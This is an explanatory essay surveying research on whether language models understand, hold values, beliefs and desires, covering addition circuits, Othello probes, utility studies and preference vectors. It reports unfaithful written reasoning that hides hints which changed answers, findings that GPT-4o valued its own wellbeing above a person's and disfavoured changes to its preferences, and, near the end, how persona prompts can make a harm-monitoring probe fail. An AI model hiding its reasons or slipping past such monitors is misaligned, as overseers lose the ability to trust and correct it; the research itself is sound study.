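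Inferring a human-like process from human-like output requires two further premises. The test must measure the same thing in a model as in a person, and a system with the model's training must be unlikely to produce that output through a process unlike the human one. Predicting what the model will do in a new situation also requires assuming that the process behind the test output will operate there.

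### Two opposite errors

Keller and Eisenmann argue against two errors. The anthropomorphic error is to skip these premises and attribute a human mind to the model. The anthropocentric error is to deny that a model has an ability because it does the task differently from a person or makes a mistake no person would make.

Either mistake is possible with the story about the transparent bag of popcorn. It would have been anthropomorphic to credit GPT-3.5 with theory of mind because it passed the original version. But Tomer Ullman, who altered the story, may also have been too quick to conclude from the failures that models probably have no theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann describe a later study in which Pi and colleagues examined models' errors on such stories. Many arose because the models had not worked out that people can see into a transparent bag, and many disappeared when the researchers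 stated this explicitly. Adults don't need to be told this, but a system that has only read about bags might, even if it can track beliefs. The study doesn't prove that the models can track beliefs, since the added explanation also brings them closer to the answer.

Marr's distinction between levels of analysis helps avoid both errors. A model may well match people at the computational level, by giving the right sum even for numbers it hasn't seen before, but differ from them at the algorithmic level, by never carrying a digit.

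### How a model adds, and how it explains its answer

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how their company's model Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. One route through the network estimates the sum at about 92. Another computes that it ends in 5, and the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A third computes that the last two digits are 95. The routes run in parallel and together produce the answer. Beckmann and Queloz see some resemblance between the routes for final digits and the way people carry, but a person works through the columns in sequence and doesn't need an estimate of the total.

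When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method. Treating this as an observation of its own workings would be anthropomorphic, because the model could learn to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, while training on the answers could lead it to use quite different steps. But it would be anthropocentric to conclude from the wrong explanation that the model can't really add. Studies of other language models have also found parallel shortcuts for addition, so the result is probably not specific to this model.

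An explanation given after an answer can't have helped produce that answer. Reasoning models write out their steps first, so those steps could influence the answer. But they may have no effect, and even if they have one, they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect what drives the answer.

The evidence on the first question is mixed. In Vankov and colleagues' experiments, making a model write more or less mostly didn't change its accuracy. Writing may matter more for judgments of taste. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had five models compare job applicants' cover letters that differed in the cultural values they expressed, such as individualism or collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly shifted ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. The effect was largest for letters that stressed the long term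 or the short term. Writing reasons evidently changed the ratings, but the reasons may still be inaccurate.

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something in the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 experiment, a team at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning models they tested usually didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The rest of that reasoning may have been accurate, but a reader would not have learned why the answer changed.

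Written reasoning can still carry information about a model's internal state. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in models' activations that seems to track whether things are going well. Activations along it are higher for correct code than for corrupted code. Pushing activations along this direction changed how confident the models said they were and how often they backtracked. So a model's written doubts and restarts can depend on an internal state that researchers can identify, but the experiment can't show that the model would mention every influence on its answer.

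### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, an idea with a long history in philosophy. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models, each with its own kind of mechanism.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the many forms in which the same thing can appear. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that was active when the input was a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a description of it in any of several languages. The direction also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

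*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and keeps the facts up to date. The best example comes from Othello, a board game in which a single move can flip many discs from one colour to the other. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board. Nearly all the moves it produced were legal. Probes recovered the state of each of the 64 squares from its activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. When the researchers changed the model's representation of a disc from black to white, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

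*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round after 112 as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 plus 71 is 126, which becomes 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

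The researchers worked out what it had learned. The network turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how fast the angle goes round the circle. It combines the two angles with school trigonometry, using rules such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score:

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The score is 1 when *c* is right. With *k* = 1, however, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, 13. The network solves this by doing the calculation for five values of *k* and adding the scores, since only the right answer scores highly on all five.

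Hardly anyone adds like this, but the method works for every possible sum, so it would be odd to deny that the network found a principle. Conditions were favourable, though, because the network had one narrow task and found the general method only when training also penalised large weights, a penalty that favours simple solutions.

### Many mechanisms side by side

Large language models learn a great many tasks and have room to store several ways of doing each. Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix" of mechanisms. These range from memorised text to rough shortcuts to general procedures, and they operate in parallel without much central control. When Claude 3.5 is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, words like "plays" activate one pathway that makes all sports more likely answers, and the name activates another that makes basketball more likely. The Othello model combines its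 representation of the board with rules of thumb, and seems to rely less on that representation towards the end of a game.

A worse mechanism can also override a good one. Researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of simple arguments, regardless of their content. But other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible, and these can outweigh the circuit. A model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit. Someone who had found only the first circuit might expect the model to judge both correctly.

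People take shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They illustrate this with a remark by Einstein about the aim of science, which is a high standard for people in general. Models that backtrack on their own steps may also have some of this ability. Whether or not people and models differ in this way, a high test score can come from a general procedure or from many shortcuts that happened to fit the questions, and which of these produced it affects how well we should expect the model to do on new questions.

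### Coherent choices

The same problem arises for values. A model's answers may sound like a person's values either because something like those values guides its choices or because such answers are common in its training text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by checking whether a model's choices were consistent with one another.

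They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and required them to choose one. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because models don't always choose the same way, each utility has a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

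P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), and the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

Utilities can describe choices well only if the choices are consistent. No set of utilities fits someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A model that chose at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

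Some of the values that Mazeika and colleagues inferred were disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They derived these exchange rates, which the model never stated, by fitting a curve to its choices between different numbers of lives. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

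The low rate of cycles shows that the choices weren't random, but it doesn't show that values produced them. A program that always picked the outcome with the shorter description would also rarely produce cycles, even though its choices wouldn't depend on what the descriptions meant. The results on gambles and open questions are better evidence, because a rule about wording would not easily explain them. The evidence from inside the models is weaker, because it comes only from probes that predict the utilities from activations.

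### Answers that change with the question

Khan and colleagues tested whether the values measured in language models stay the same when the question format changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of a format change for a difference in values as large as a typical one between countries.

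Khan and colleagues then retested the finding about lives in different countries, again with GPT-4o. When the model had to favour one side on a four-point scale, it preferred some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. When a fifth option meaning "no preference" was added, the model chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked.

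That conclusion may go too far. A prejudiced person would also tick "no preference" if the form allowed it, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny a preference when asked outright. The neutral answer could be a learned response to a sensitive question. The two results are compatible, and which one matters depends on how people use the model. The forced choice is the better guide if the model has to pick one of two patients, while the neutral answer is more informative if the model can say that their nationality is irrelevant.

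Forced choices have another weakness. Researchers usually present each pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first option can't favour either outcome. But a model that always chose the first option would then pick each outcome half the time and appear indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns about this, and also reports that translating 18 dilemmas into English shifted eight models' measured preferences by about 0.20 on average and reversed two to six preferences per model. Translation changed the absolute profiles but not how they related to one another.

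The most extensive study so far suggests that a model's answers vary a good deal from query to query, but around a stable centre. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 625 scenarios to put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They placed the results, along with the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten value scales, which include power, tradition and stimulation. For most models, the centre lay outside the human range. Most models were further from the country they most resembled than any two countries were from each other (at most 0.484). Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any one country did.

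Khan and colleagues also found that models don't answer like people in any country, even when told to answer as someone from a given country would. With one set of instructions, the gap between the models' answers and people's was 6.14 times the gap between the answers of people in different countries. With instructions that software had optimised for this purpose, the ratio was 1.94.

Zhang and colleagues take the stable centre as proof that models have values, which they define as a latent and stable structure of preferences. The data support a narrower claim, because an average over hundreds of scenarios can be stable even if it predicts individual answers poorly. Part of their evidence that models' values resist change also comes from a test in which models had to predict emojis and repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, which shows a consistent mistake rather than a value.

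### Changing a preference inside the model

Intervening on a model can test whether a representation of its preferences affects its choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this with Gemma-3-27B. They had the model choose between two tasks at a time, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and calculated utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations. The probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for new tasks and 0.83 for topics left out of its training.

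The probe gave the researchers a direction in the activations, which they call the preference vector. They added it to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. As they moved from the strongest push against a task to the strongest push for it, the probability that the model chose it rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The model's choices therefore depend on this direction.

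It is less clear whose preferences the vector represents, but it seems to track how attractive a task is to whichever character the model is playing. By default, the model plays a helpful assistant, and harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower on the probe than harmless ones. When Gilg and colleagues instructed the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. To check whether the wording of the conversations could explain this reversal, they trained a similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text, and its scores did not flip. In open-ended conversations, steering the model along the vector appeared to make the evil character more evil.

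The preferences are more than words, since changing an activation changes the choice, but they aren't a fixed set of values that the model applies in every role. The vector may represent something broader than preference, because it also separates true statements from false ones.

Other interventions have had weaker effects. For example, raising an option on the value axis in the user's text did not make a model choose it more often. The researchers on both projects describe their findings in terms of value, yet only one of the directions controls choices of this kind. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing models along a direction associated with incentives in strategic games changed their preferences only weakly. In two models, the effect was strongest in games where the incentive alone identifies the better move.

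Another way to find out what a direction represents is to see what else changes with it. In Schwartz's theory, human values form a circle, with compatible values such as power and achievement close together and conflicting ones such as power and universalism on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared this circle with the value directions found by several methods. When a method's directions matched the circle better, pushing a model towards one value more consistently strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones. Models have apparently learned how human values are related, but they could have learned this from text about people without holding the values themselves.

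### Whether models have beliefs and desires

Calling something a value usually implies that it involves a desire, and people act on their desires based on what they believe. Finding a representation of a belief inside a model is not enough to show that the model believes anything. For example, the lookbacks that retrieve what Carla thinks is in the cup represent a character's belief, not the model's.

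In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal states that represent the world, and whether models are disposed to act in ways that beliefs and desires would explain. They argue that models meet the conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation. Models' activations carry information about the world, affect what the models do and support reasoning. Models represent colours and directions in a structure that mirrors how these are related in reality. Training selects representations for their usefulness, somewhat as evolution does.

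The main objections each rely on a particular theory of what representation requires:

| Objection | What representation is assumed to require | Goldstein and Levinstein's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Models have only read about cats and never seen one | The right causal connection to the thing represented | Cats cause people to write about cats, so there is a causal chain, and some models now process images |
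| Models are "stochastic parrots" that only predict words | A function that the representation acquired through selection | Representing the world helps to predict words, so training can select for it |
| Models memorise answers and use shortcuts | The ability to reason flexibly about new cases | The Othello model did equally well on a quarter of the possible games that its training had left out |

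These replies show that none of the objections rules out representation in every model, but they give weaker grounds for thinking that a particular answer depends on representation. The Othello model learned one small, orderly world, and the motley mix means that a large model may represent one subject well and rely on shortcuts in another.

Beliefs and desires are harder to establish, and whether a model has them again depends on the theory. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour, and that its internals don't directly matter. On this view, the best evidence comes from models that write software. They break a goal into steps, test their code and change the plan when something fails, so it is natural to describe them as wanting the program to work and believing it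 has a bug.

Goldstein and Levinstein raise several difficulties with that description. The user supplies the goal, and such agents typically start each session without memory of the last. Raphaël Millière has argued that current training produces only shallow, prompt-dependent tendencies rather than real deliberation about norms. Goldstein and Levinstein take most seriously a point made by Murray Shanahan and others, that a slight change in a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. If a system's apparent goals change with the wording, it is hard to explain its behaviour by those goals.

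They suggest two answers. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. Or a stable desire, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour. The second answer is difficult to test because almost any reply could be an attempt to please. The first fits what Gilg and colleagues found about characters, but if every conversation creates a new agent, we can infer little about what one agent wants from what another wants.

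Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief or desire is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects. On this view, the preference vector is some evidence that the model has desires, since it responds to what a task involves and influences whether the model chooses it. But a human desire has wider effects. Someone who wants to write a story will look for the time to do it and resist interruptions, and nobody has shown that the vector has such effects. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle on the representationalist view, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. For now they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

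### What developers can expect in new situations

People who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, need to know what a model will do in untested situations. They can make some progress without settling whether the model has desires. Millière and Buckner distinguish interpolation, which means handling cases similar to those in the training data, from extrapolation to quite different cases. The same distinction applies to predictions about a model. Evidence about a model's values supports predictions for situations similar to those tested, and which situations count as similar depends on the kind of evidence.

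Suppose an aid agency wants a model to rank requests for help from different countries. It first gives the model a questionnaire, and the model answers that all lives matter equally. The agency can expect similar answers to similar questions in the same language and format. If it averages over many wordings, it can also estimate the model's general tendency. But the questionnaire doesn't show how the model will rank the requests. GPT-4o, for example, declared all lives equal on one scale but favoured some countries on another.

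The agency would do better to study the model's choices, preferably in realistic cases in which only the country differs. If the same lean appears across different wordings, languages and orders, the agency can expect it in similar requests too. The prediction will be less reliable when the task changes. Even the largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' study departed from their highest-utility option in a substantial share of open questions. A model may also choose differently when it acts than when it compares descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their preferences had changed, but note that this doesn't show the models would resist such a change.

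Finding an internal cause lets the agency predict the effect of changing it. If a direction in the activations makes the model favour one country, removing that direction should reduce the preference, even for requests with unfamiliar wording, as long as the model still uses the same direction. The agency could also monitor the direction while the model works, instead of waiting for a bad decision. But the agency would have to repeat the tests for every new model, because a finding about one may not hold for another. Removing one cause also may not be enough, since other mechanisms may produce the same preference.

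Gilg and colleagues point out a more specific danger for monitoring. Developers might train a probe on the helpful assistant and use a low score as a sign that the model is considering something harmful. If a user then gets the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks can score higher than harmless ones, and the probe will miss the case it was meant to catch. Developers therefore need to test such a probe under many roles and instructions, including ones chosen to make it fail.
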